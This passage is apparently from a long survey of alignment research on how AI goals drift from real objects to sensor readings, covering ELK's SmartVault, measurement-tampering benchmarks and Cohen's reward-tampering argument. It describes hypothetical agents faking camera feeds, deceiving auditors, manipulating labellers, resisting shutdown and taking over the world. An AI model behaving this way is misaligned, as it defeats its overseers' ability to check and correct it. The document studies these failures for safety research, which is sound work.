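If the designer can't specify the link, perhaps the agent can learn it. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, asks how an agent that sees healthy patients as pixels on a webcam could acquire a goal about the patients. He proposes testing any solution on an agent that has a causal model and can form concepts at any level of it, including its own percepts. The agent must learn a goal and pursue it. It must also be able to fool its own sensors, and it passes only if it still pursues the goal's object in the world rather than the sensor readings.

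The problem has to include a way for the agent to fool its sensors, because an agent that can't reach its camera behaves well whether it values gems or pixels. Arbital's article on environmental goals, which describes the apricot agent from the introduction, makes the same point about its toy world. If some percept in that world always matched the apricot, an agent could appear to solve the problem by valuing that percept.

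The article suggests two approaches. One is to identify the apricot variable while the agent is still passive, and design the agent to keep pursuing that variable as its powers grow. The other is to train it not to tamper. The designer repeatedly widens the agent's range of actions, each time adding easier ways to earn the reward without an apricot. At first an extra signal, Q, marks each of these as fake. Then the designer switches Q off, widens the range further, and checks whether the agent avoids the new fakes while getting better at producing apricots.

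Yudkowsky thought that training against tampering was closer to something people could try with existing software, but suspected that it might teach the agent only not to tamper with the signal itself. He would trust the training less if somebody else started interfering with the reward button. The same test would work on the diamond machine if someone else taped up the photograph. A machine that values diamonds would still have a reason to dig, but one that has only learned not to use tape could settle for looking at the picture.

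Learning from marked examples tends to favour the later links in the chain, as the scarf in the introduction illustrated, and more data can make this worse. Suppose somebody marks 1,000 pictures as showing diamonds, but five of them show convincing glass. The concept "looks like a diamond" fits every mark. Under the concept "diamond", the five are random errors, and at an error rate of 0.5%, encoding them takes about 45 bits. An agent that prefers short explanations will choose "looks like a diamond" unless that concept takes over 45 bits more to describe than "diamond" does. With 10,000 pictures and the same error rate, the margin grows to about 454 bits, while the description of "looks like a diamond" stays the same length.

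Arbital's strawberry article considers capping the complexity of the concept so that it can't include a model of the person doing the marking. Yudkowsky worries that the forbidden model would reappear as a very complicated property of the strawberry. Another option is conservatism, where the agent stays close to the training examples. If every strawberry in training came from the supermarket, the agent goes to the supermarket. A conservative diamond machine wouldn't tape up photographs, since no example involved tape, but it would be a poor maximizer because it would never discover a better way to make diamonds.

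The agent could also ask its programmers which of the possible goals they meant, which Yudkowsky prefers to having it pursue a weighted mixture of them. But the agent then needs to know who its programmers are, and if its definition of them mentions carbon atoms, the same crisis can make them disappear from its model. Defining them by their messages instead ("whatever arrives from this keyboard") makes them a percept, which the agent could learn to produce by typing the messages itself.

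Arbital credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with a stranger difficulty. An agent that can reason about distant superintelligences must consider that they might run many simulations of agents with exactly its percepts. If it can't tell whether it is one of those, the most probable cause of its diamond pictures could be a computer somewhere else, running whatever its owners chose. The agent would then be looking outside a supposed simulation, as AIXI-atomic does, even though its model of physics was correct.

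### The pointers problem

Human goals have the same structure. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, treats a person as an agent whose causal model is made mostly of latent variables, which the person infers but never observes directly. Human values are mostly about latent variables such as trees, atoms and other people's happiness. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily. That hope is about the missing person, so a false report of their happiness wouldn't fulfil it.

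An AI that tries to help has to work out what, if anything, these variables correspond to in the world or in its own model. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. The AI may predict badly if it adopts the person's model, but its own model may not define the things the person values. De Blanc's translation was an attempt to find such a correspondence from predictions alone.

A person's behaviour doesn't reveal everything they value. An agent can raise its total utility without calculating it, because it only needs to know what its actions change. People can therefore value the happiness of strangers they will never affect without showing it in anything they do.

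Wentworth's sharpest example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to think they are, but ghosts don't exist. An accurate world model would still include the person's belief about ghosts, because that belief is a real pattern in their brain. An AI that had to find a referent for every term could choose this belief, and then help by convincing the person that the ghosts are happy. This would redirect the goal onto an internal representation, with no object in the world as an alternative referent. Wentworth accepts that some concepts probably have no referent, so a sensible rebinding rule needs to be able to return "nothing".

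Diamonds are easier to find in a changed model. Wentworth illustrates why with trees. Examining one tree tells you something about others, so even an alien with a very different model could notice the pattern. The natural latents in the corridor section are a later attempt to make this idea exact.

The same substitution can happen when an AI learns through a person's senses. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks worlds low when news pictures show mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that never made the news. The AI concludes that people mostly want massacres kept out of sight. Having people rank the AI's possible actions instead avoids this only if they can predict what those actions would do, and some actions might not fit their model of the world. For example, a premodern person would have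 had no way to assess genetic engineering.

### Is the problem an artefact of hand-coding?

In comments on Arbital's article, Christiano doubted that the diamond maximizer was a good way to study these problems. He argued that because the toy goal is so simple, people are tempted to specify a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it. Everyone agrees that this approach is a dead end for real values, and he thought this was almost as clear for diamonds.

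He expected a serious design to learn what words refer to from its perceptions. After a change in physics, such an agent could relearn what "programmer" means by the same mechanism it used the first time. More likely, its beliefs about programmers would adjust along with its other beliefs. He added that the MIRI researchers he had talked to retreated to a subtler justification when he pressed them, and that he knew of no public write-up of it. He granted that getting agents to care about things in the real world seemed to be a real problem.

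Christiano's argument works well against AIXI-atomic, which fails only because somebody wrote "type 6" into its goal, but it helps much less with redirection. A mechanism that learned "diamond" from webcam pictures, when the agent's model contained only a table and some objects, would have picked out the gem because there was little else to pick. When the agent runs the mechanism again on a model that includes lenses, sensors and memory cells, those become candidates too, and the old pictures fit several of them equally well. For redirection, learning the goal therefore shifts the difficulty from describing diamond in the right physics to choosing the right link in the causal chain between the gem and the agent's percepts.

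### Training an agent to value diamonds

Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, describes how ordinary training might produce an AI that makes a lot of diamonds, without relying on definitions. Turner presents it as an invented story with many guessed details. Its aim is more modest than that of Yudkowsky's problem, because Turner thinks an agent that maximises a single quantity is extremely hard to build and not a natural product of training.

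In the story, a large network first learns to predict a wide range of data, which gives it a world model that includes a concept of diamond. It learns to move by imitating people, some of whom are walking towards diamonds. Then its trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects that aren't diamonds. Because the network already has a concept that separates the rewarded cases from the rest, training should most easily produce a rule like "if a diamond is nearby, approach it".

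Turner calls this kind of learned influence on decisions a shard. The tasks get harder, from walking across a room to winning at chess, but each ends with a diamond, so the diamond shard keeps getting stronger. Turner expects other shards to form too, including a weak one for reward. Eventually the agent understands its own training. If it still bases most of its decisions on diamonds, it will avoid changes to itself that would lead to fewer diamonds.

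For redirection, the most useful part of this plan is its order. The diamond machine had its goal first and discovered cameras later, so its category D had never needed to separate a gem from an image. Turner's agent would probably know about gems, cameras and photographs before its first reward, which leaves its goal less room to slide from one to another. (Turner's list of things to penalise doesn't include a photograph of a diamond, but a trainer could easily add one. Turner also passes on the idea of putting a "diamond" label beneath each diamond to activate the concept more strongly, which would give the agent one more thing that accompanied every reward.)

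Turner considers whether the agent might look for an input that fools its own diamond concept, and answers by comparing the agent to someone who likes spending time with friends. That person could plan to be deceived into thinking they were with friends, but they foresee that they would really be alone and daydreaming, so the plan doesn't appeal to them. This resembles Everitt and colleagues' argument about agents that judge plans by their current beliefs, and it has the same limit, since it protects the goal only as long as the agent's concept of diamond refers to gems.

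Turner lists a threat to that among the plan's open questions. The agent might think it is a robot and then learn that it is a program running across a server farm. It would then be unclear whether its desire to be near diamonds still applies, and what the diamonds would have to be near. In Turner's story, the finished agent has several diamond-related drives, including drives to be near diamonds and to see them. For a program on a server farm, seeing is receiving a camera feed, so without any change in physics, a drive to see diamonds could turn into a drive to receive that feed.

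Nate Soares of MIRI replied in October 2022 that the plan would fail earlier than this. He thought a robot trained only to approach diamonds wouldn't learn to think, and that training it on tasks that required thinking would give it other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The agent could also end up valuing glittering things, stones cut in a particular style, or being close to diamonds. Its final goal would depend on how it resolved conflicts among these when it reflected on them, and Soares saw no argument that it would end up pursuing diamonds.

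He also objected that Turner had changed the question. The original problem was to make an agent that *definitely* optimizes one simple thing, because anyone who could do that would have learned how to aim a mind at a target. Turner answered that the plan had never claimed to solve that problem, and that MIRI shouldn't have chosen it anyway. Turner agreed that failing to form the right diamond shard was a main way the plan could go wrong, but thought fairly simple interventions might fix it. He also thought other shards could exist alongside a strong diamond shard, which would weigh against any plan that didn't lead to actual diamonds.

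That last step assumes that "actual diamonds" means the same thing to the agent before and after it reflects, but Turner's question about the server farm leaves that open. Soares's objection doesn't resolve it either, because he is concerned with which shard prevails, and a diamond shard could prevail and still end up referring to a camera feed.

*Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters*, a LessWrong post from January 2023, says that plans like Turner's need "magic", steps that nobody yet knows how to carry out. One such step is probably getting early lessons to shape later ones, which Turner's plan relies on. A reader of his post suspected that this effect becomes very weak in large networks, in which case the order of training would protect the goal less than it seems to.

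### Looking for what people can handle

A more recent proposal starts from human abilities to locate valued objects. Q Home (2025), in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, suggests that people by default care only about variables they could, in principle, easily optimize or understand. If so, the search for what people value covers only a small and fairly simple part of the model, however strange the true laws of physics are.

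*Half-baked idea*, an undated LessWrong post, applies similar reasoning to a room full of animals that an AI sees through a camera. The animals in the video move continuously, at certain speeds, and have certain sizes. The AI looks for a world model that contains objects with these properties. One such model contains only the camera's screen, and an AI that adopted it would care about moving pixels. To avoid this, the post has the AI prefer the model with the most such objects, since the world contains many animals and other moving things that never appear on camera. This rule also needs some limit on complexity, or the AI could add as many objects to its model as it liked.

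The same post describes a video game whose world consists of small coloured balls. The player wants to push boxes, which are made of balls, to a certain place. Single balls keep swapping positions at random and light particles move too fast to handle, so boxes are the easiest things to control. The AI should therefore conclude that the player cares about boxes.

Ease of control distinguishes boxes from balls but not from pictures of boxes, because people can also easily control what they see, for example by closing their eyes, as the post notes. The post also ranks controllable things by how much a model of them predicts. In its example, a model of clouds of atoms predicts much more than a model of chairs. This ranking might favour a diamond over its image, since a diamond in a drawer still affects what happens when somebody opens the drawer. A commenter objected that the AI might also find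 the chosen properties in cells, atoms or quantum fields, and that the method left too much of the work to whoever chose the properties.

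## The vault camera: learning a concept from human labels

A designer could show the agent labelled examples and let it work out what they have in common, instead of choosing the right properties. Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, imagines teaching a system to build bridges from examples that people have collected and labelled as successful bridge-building or not.

In the simplest version, a neural network learns to classify whether the camera shows bridge-building, and the agent seeks whatever the network classifies as bridge-building. The agent can play a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The designer can add an example with a television in it and label it "not bridge-building", but nobody can anticipate every trick. The agent may also keep learning new tricks while the classifier stays the same.

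Demski calls the next version model-utility learning. The agent learns a model of the world purely by trying to predict well, and a separate classifier learns to recognise bridge-building in the states of that model. When the television plays the video, an accurate model contains a television and no bridge, so the classifier rejects the trick. Demski thinks it might reject even tricks it has never seen, because none of them involves physically building a bridge. To handle ontological crises, the designer retrains the classifier after each change of model, using the old examples as the new model represents them, so nobody has to translate the goal.

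### A concept that no label can refute

However, somebody recorded, looked at and labelled the examples, and a good enough model of the world includes those events. The classifier could therefore learn that bridge-building means "the situations that people recorded for this system and labelled as bridge-building". Demski points out that this concept always fits the labels at least as well as the intended one. It fits better if someone labels a pier as a bridge by mistake.

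Designers usually separate two concepts by finding an example that fits only one of them. One reader of Demski's post asked whether the problem was just overfitting, as when a machine that learned the piano in a green room takes "playing the piano" to mean playing it in a green room. One example from a blue room would correct that mistake, but correcting the label concept would require an example that people had both labelled and not labelled as bridge-building, which is impossible.

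The diamond machine would acquire the label concept along with the better model, because its old model had no people in it. A machine that settled on this concept would have a reason to take over the labelling. Another reader worried about a similar concept, "whatever causes a person to include it among the examples", which an agent could satisfy by creating stimuli that overwhelm people's judgement.

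Demski's third option is to have people judge the hypotheses directly. He isn't sure how this should work, but in one version, people classify made-up situations, including some in worlds where nobody evaluates bridges. Suppose the system describes a world with a bridge across a river and no people. Anyone judging this case would call it a bridge, but under the label concept it isn't one, because nobody in that world labels anything.

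The drawback is that the system must explain its hypotheses in terms people understand. A river and a bridge are easy to describe, but a learned model may consist of millions of unnamed numbers, and someone has to work out which of them represent a bridge.

### The predictor and the reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned this difficulty into a research problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. A learned model called the predictor takes the camera's view so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record. People judge these videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos look good.

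Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so the search might find one that swaps the diamond for a fake or makes the camera show a false picture. But the predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Information that a model uses but doesn't output is called latent knowledge.

To extract this knowledge, the designers attach a second output, the "reporter", to the predictor. It reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The designers can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. For example, they could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will keep answering correctly in harder cases.

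Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. They suppose the predictor and the person each reason with a network of variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each position in the room, while the person has one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

The direct translator reports what the predictor knows. It computes the person's variable from the predictor's variables, in this case by checking each position for a diamond. The human simulator reports what a person watching the camera would believe. It takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, then imitates the person's reasoning about them. The following made-up cases show how the two would answer the question about the pedestal:

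| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | the diamond | yes | yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | an empty pedestal | no | no |
| A robber takes the diamond and hangs up a crooked photograph | an obvious photograph | no | no |
| A robber takes the diamond and feeds the camera a perfect fake | the diamond | no | yes |

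The first three cases could appear in the training data, and the two reporters agree on them. The designers would leave out the last case if they knew they couldn't judge it. If they included it by mistake, they would label it "yes", which would favour the human simulator.

The human simulator is a kind of rebinding. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes it as a map between two models that translates the observations correctly and fills in the rest with what a human would infer. "Diamond" then refers to whatever would make a viewer believe a diamond is there. If the SmartVault chose its actions based on this reporter's answers, it would have an incentive to fool the camera.

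Unlike Demski's label concept, this concept has a definite answer for situations that nobody has labelled, which makes it easier to refute. One correct label on the perfect fake would be enough, so Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to obtain such labels.

### Labels from people who know more

A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits weakness 9, while the observer happens to check weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer.

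But training could produce a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, one who checks all hundred. This reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics so that they could label more cases, but the same problem would return with any attack the assistants don't understand. Christiano and colleagues think that teaching people to understand everything the predictor has learned could take far more computation than training the predictor.

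They also consider having people adopt whatever model predicts best. That model might have no variable for diamonds or robbers, and people who adopted it would then have their own ontological crisis. They could predict the video very well but wouldn't know how to label anything except the video.

### Penalties and counterexamples

If the two reporters fit the labels equally well, the designers could penalise some feature of the human simulator's inner workings, and training would then favour the reporter with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues test such ideas in a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a possible situation in which it fails. The situation doesn't have to be likely, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case.

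One proposal is to penalise complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, whereas the direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. The penalty therefore favours the direct translator as long as the predictor is simple.

A more detailed predictor can make the direct translator longer than the human simulator. Suppose it takes a million bits to describe how a person interprets a video. If the predictor tracks whole objects, a direct translator that looks up the diamond might take a hundred bits. If the predictor tracks atoms, the translator also needs a rule for recognising a diamond among them. If it tracks quantum fields, the translator needs another rule for finding the atoms. Each layer makes the translator longer, but the human simulator stays the same length because it uses only the predicted video, whose format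 hasn't changed. Once the translator is longer than a million bits, the penalty favours the human simulator.

Percepts have a fixed format, so a goal about them avoids any ontological crisis, but here that same format makes the wrong concept easy to learn. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example is unrealistic and that translation can't grow more complicated forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. But they note that the inner workings of existing networks are already messy enough to make translation complicated.

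Another proposal is to penalise reporters that rely on late parts of the predictor's computation. The predicted video comes last, so a reporter that depends on it can't answer until the whole computation is done. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, which tears some time later. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also worked out whether the screen will tear.

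The breaker replies with a more careful robber, who first rigs the camera so that nobody could notice a theft and then decides whether to steal. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can tell what people will believe before it can tell what will happen to the diamond. A reporter could save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds that the diamond will be safe *or* that people will think so, which would be before the robber had touched the diamond.

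ARC then invited proposals from the public. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in prizes. Some entrants suggested rewarding a reporter for giving different answers in different situations. In the first and last rows of the table above, the camera shows the same thing, so the human simulator gives the same answer, while the direct translator gives different ones. But a reporter could earn this reward without tracking the diamond, by using the predictor's internal state as a random number to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible.

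### Growing the reporter along with the predictor

The prize proposal closest to an ontological crisis is to train a series of reporters, one for each of several gradually better predictors. With the simplest predictor, direct translation may well be the easiest way to answer. Training penalizes each later reporter only for how much it differs from the one before. Switching to a human simulator would be a large change, so small updates should preserve direct translation.

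The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor may acquire a new way of representing the world. Its example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A predictor could start by tracking every cell, then add a method that tracks "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid, and average the two predictions. Even if the new method gets very little weight at first, a direct translator still needs a complete new part to interpret it. If imitating a person is simpler than building that part, training will add a human simulator for the new method and keep direct translation for the old one.

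The resulting reporter would answer honestly or not depending on how the predictor represented a fact. Similarly, D in the diamond machine could still refer to the gem when the machine reasoned with its old model, but to the picture when it used the new one. Tests that relied on reasoning with the old model wouldn't reveal that D sometimes referred to the picture.

None of these counterexamples proves that the problem is unsolvable. In 2021, Christiano put the chance of finding a solution that works even in the worst case at about 50%. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) rest
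ate the problem using causal influence diagrams, which represent both an agent's training environment and the agent's picture of the world. They use the diagrams to define honesty and to separate observable variables from latent ones. They too describe giving answers that people would judge to be true as a natural but undesirable way for an agent to generalise.

### A vault made of code

Experimenters can test easier versions of the problem by hiding the truth from the training process while keeping it for themselves. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for this purpose. In one, the vault is a Python list that contains a "Diamond" object, and a protector and a robber alter it with short pieces of code. Three measurements follow: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's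 printed description includes the word "Diamond".

In one example, the protector alters the vault's code so that two of the three checks always pass. The robber then replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard, so the hardness check passes too. All three measurements indicate that the diamond is still in the vault.

The training data had 5,000 trusted snippets, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Among the untrusted snippets, 40% passed all three checks with the diamond present and 10% passed them without it. Another 35% failed every check, and 15% gave mixed results. A language model with 350 million parameters learned to predict individual measurements with an AUROC of 0.97. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.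 The task was to turn this model into a detector that could tell whether the diamond was present when all three checks passed, without any labels for the untrusted snippets.

The technique that worked best on most of the datasets used evidence of failed tampering. If a robber fools only two of the three checks, the mixed result reveals the attempt. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to distinguish mixed results from trusted snippets, then applied it to the cases where every check passed. On the vault data, this technique was one of four that beat the simple baselines, although the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about whether the four performed nearly as well as a probe trained on the true answers. On a dataset of programming problems, the simple baselines did better than the new techniques.

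For another dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to meet a profit target and sometimes deceives its auditor instead. Some detectors trained on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate fake successes above real ones. They had learned a feature that indicated real success in the trusted stories but fake success elsewhere.

The mixed results were useful because some tampering failed. In an Alignment Forum post also titled *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, the team concedes that some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail. They also wrote the tampering code themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether the technique would catch methods an AI discovered.

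### Models that know better than they answer

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a false rule when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, a sum counts as correct under Bob's rule only if its first digit is one too high. The team made 96 such models, using 12 sets of questions.

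The probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. In Alice's cases the model's answer is also the correct answer, so a probe could learn to predict either one. A probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would fail on Bob's questions, just as a human simulator fails when the camera shows a fake.

Most of the probes found the correct answer instead. The best method reached an AUROC of roughly 0.79, closing 75% of the gap between a probe that followed Bob's errors (about 0.53 on average) and one trained on the truth in Alice's cases (about 0.87). On questions no harder than the training ones, it closed 89% of the gap. A separate detector, trained only on Alice's easy questions, could distinguish Bob's cases from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

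The probes generalised best from the middle layers and less predictably from the later ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer that is nearly as informative as the best. This resembles ARC's idea of penalising reporters that rely on late parts of the computation, and it helped here. But the models had learned from human text, so their concepts were probably close to human ones. Bob's rules were also much simpler than a model of what a person would believe. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about a predictor that represents the world very differently from humans.

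### Newer experiments

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes generalise reasonably well with limited supervision and presents them as a promising approach to latent knowledge. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), however, concludes that existing probes don't give accurate labels or reliable confidence estimates for the model's own knowledge. Its objection is that the labels used to train a probe record what people know, which may differ from what the model knows. People can check a map and label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, but they don't know how the model classifies that sentence. A probe could also make the human simulator's mistake, since one that detects what people believe would fit the labels as well as one that detects the truth.

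Other researchers look for knowledge that a model conceals. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt, but they recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model, with direct access to the model's internal states. The secret-word experiment shows that people can recover a concept they already share with the model, though the researchers also knew what kind of answer to look for.

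In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to change what a model learns from bad labels by telling it during training how reliable each evaluator is, then asking it to answer for a better evaluator than any it has seen. In one experiment, a model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned *s* points, where *s* measured how easily the evaluator was swayed. During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. In the final test, the model received a label for an *s* of 0.

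Without labels, the model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. With labels, it accepted 21.6% on average, and its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. The model learned to follow the label in six of the nine training runs and stayed about as agreeable as before in the other three.

The rewards help to explain both the failure without labels and the success with them. If the values of *s* were spread evenly, accepting a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it, so the model without labels had no incentive to improve. With labels, the model could learn that honesty earned more whenever *s* was below 1. Its training therefore already included strict evaluators, and the final test required only more of the same behavior.

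A second experiment went further beyond the training data. Harris and colleagues trained a model on political articles that all leaned left or right, each labeled with its slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. An automated grader rated 64.8% of the responses as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before training on the slanted articles, so the labels prevented only part of the decline.

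ARC had considered a similar idea among the prize entries and doubted that it would work in the worst case. A model can learn how each kind of evaluator in the data behaves, but its predictions might be arbitrary for an evaluator that could never have produced any data. In the vault, that would be an evaluator whom no camera trick could fool. The model already understood the word "unbiased" from human writing, but such writing might not help it describe what this evaluator would notice.

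### Asking for approval first

Demski compares the three ways of learning a goal with three designs for an agent. The first, a reward maximiser, has a reason to hack whatever supplies its reward, which Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. The second judges plans by its present utility function, so it has no such reason. Demski calls it an "observation-utility agent", although its utility needn't be about its observations. But if its utility function measures how much people like a plan, the agent may be able to manipulate those people, which Demski calls the hard problem of wireheading. The third is Christiano's approval-directed agent, which chooses each action by whether a person would approve of it and doesn't plan ahead to maximise approval.

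*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) defends the idea, but not Christiano's proposed training methods. A brainwashed supervisor would approve of the brainwashing, but the current supervisor would not. The post gives a human example in which Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could impress Hugh by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest, but imagining what Hugh would think of the trick puts him off trying it.

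A diamond machine with an imagined supervisor of this kind would have a reason not to tape up the photograph, even if D had come to refer to the pixels. The supervisor would judge the plan, and a plan to fool the webcam or take over the labelling sounds bad whatever D means. Because it covers the labelling, this is at least a partial reply to Demski's problem.

The post leaves two difficulties open. First, no real person could check billions of plans, so the agent needs a learned imitation of its supervisor, which may differ from the real one. One commenter objected that nothing will correct the imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good. Second, the supervisor may not understand the plan. In the SmartVault, a plan is a long list of actuator commands, so the supervisor has to rely on a description of their effects. If a human simulator produces that description, the supervisor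 will read that the diamond is still on the pedestal and approve a plan that replaces it with a fake.

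## The magic box: learning a goal from a reward signal

People labelled the vault's training cases in advance, but a reward signal keeps arriving while the agent acts, so the agent can experiment on whatever produces it. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealised agent that infers its goal from such a signal. They find that the agent can never distinguish the signal from what the signal is about. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleased them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

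Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The number is always right, so a badly chosen measure can't be the cause of what follows. A camera points at the display, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect that reward. Its designers hope it will raise the number by improving the world.

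### The box and the camera

To plan well, the agent needs some account of where its reward comes from. On the "distal" account, the reward equals the number on the box. On the "proximal" account, it equals the number the camera sees. (Cohen takes both words from a problem in the philosophy of mind, the problem of distal content.) The agent can test the two accounts by holding a card with a different number in front of the camera:

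| Situation | Number on the box | Number the camera sees | Box hypothesis predicts | Camera hypothesis predicts | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A card reading "1" covers the display | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the agent starts 99% sure of the box hypothesis. A thousand days with a clear view don't change that, but after one day with the card, it has to drop the hypothesis altogether.

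As with the photograph test in the introduction, the experiment could not have had the opposite result, because the reward reaches the agent through the camera. A test can count against the camera hypothesis only if it supports a hypothesis about something even closer to the agent, such as the wire behind the camera.

The agent is also right about its wiring, since its reward has always depended on what the camera saw. The designers cared only about the box, but nothing in the agent's experience shows this.

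Whether the agent would bother with the card depends on its prior and on what it stands to gain. Suppose honest work keeps the box at 0.8, preparing the card costs 0.8 in lost work, and the agent has N steps left afterwards. If the camera hypothesis is true, the card raises its reward by 0.2 at every step. The test is worth its cost when

P(camera) × 0.2 × N > 0.8, or P(camera) > 4/N.

With five steps left, the agent has to be more than 80% sure of the camera hypothesis. That threshold falls to 0.4% with a thousand steps left and to 0.0004% with a million.

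The prior depends on the agent's world model. Suppose the agent favours short explanations as Hibbard's does, halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit. If its model contains no cameras, the camera hypothesis has to describe one from scratch. If this takes 40 bits more than the box hypothesis, the test is worthwhile only for an agent with more than about 4.4 trillion steps left. Once the agent has learned about cameras for other reasons, the hypothesis can refer to the model's existing description of them. If it then needs only 3 bits more than the box hypothesis, it has a probability of one in nine, and 37 steps are enough. The better model makes the camera hypothesis short enough to be worth testing, even though it provides no evidence for it.

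One of the interviewers suggested covering the display during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that somebody has to tell it through a signal, such as a button. The camera hypothesis then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless the button is pressed", which fits the training data just as well. This version is slightly longer, and Cohen thought that many such complications might make the camera hypothesis too unlikely for the agent to consider. He wanted people to work out whether that is reasonable. In the example above, ten extra bits would multiply the number of steps required by roughly a thousand.

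### What the argument assumes

Cohen presents the argument as resting on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

- It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands the value of information.
- It doesn't start out regarding the box hypothesis as far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
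- It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
- Its range of actions is rich enough that some plan would let it take over the world.
- It can beat a weaker opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

The possibility of a takeover and the ability to beat weaker opponents matter only for the catastrophe that Cohen expects. An agent that values the camera's number over a long future has a reason to guard the camera against everything, including comets and people who want to switch it off. Cohen thinks it would use all the energy it could get for this, leaving none for growing food. Even if the agent overwrote its own memory instead, he argues, it would have to secure the computer or risk being shut down the next day.

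The redirection itself needs only the first four assumptions, and the ones about the prior and the cost of testing seem to carry most of the weight. Cohen gives examples where each fails. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a story about a planet with a computer on it that simulates chess. The program would spend no time on the longer story, and has no obvious way to test it with pawn moves. Cheap testing fails for a short-sighted agent, because an experiment uses up too much of the time it cares about. (Cohen warns that an agent that cares only about the next hour might still break the clock that ends the hour.)

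He has also designed a pessimistic agent that breaks the assumption about rational planning. It judges each plan by the worst forecast among its plausible models. Covering the display is a new kind of action, so some plausible model will probably predict that it goes badly, and the agent leaves the card alone. It would be just as wary of new ways to improve the world.

The table also relies on an assumption that isn't on Cohen's list, that a reward received under the card counts as evidence about the goal. An agent could understand cards and cameras, fully expect a reward of 1, and still think that its goal is the number on the box. The camera and box hypotheses would then both fit both rows, so the agent would have no evidence against either. Before Cohen's argument appeared, Hutter had worked with Tom Everitt on agents that treat reward in roughly this way, as evidence that might be false.

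### Losing on purpose

Everitt and Hutter call their approach value reinforcement learning. The agent has one set of beliefs about what reward it will observe and another about which utility function is true. A referee gives reward according to the true function, but the agent sees only what its sensor passes on.

In their chess example, the agent can steer the game to a neutral position or lose it, and it can also set its sensor to report whatever it likes. It considers two possible goals:

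| Possible goal | Probability | Value of a neutral position | Value of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (the true goal) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

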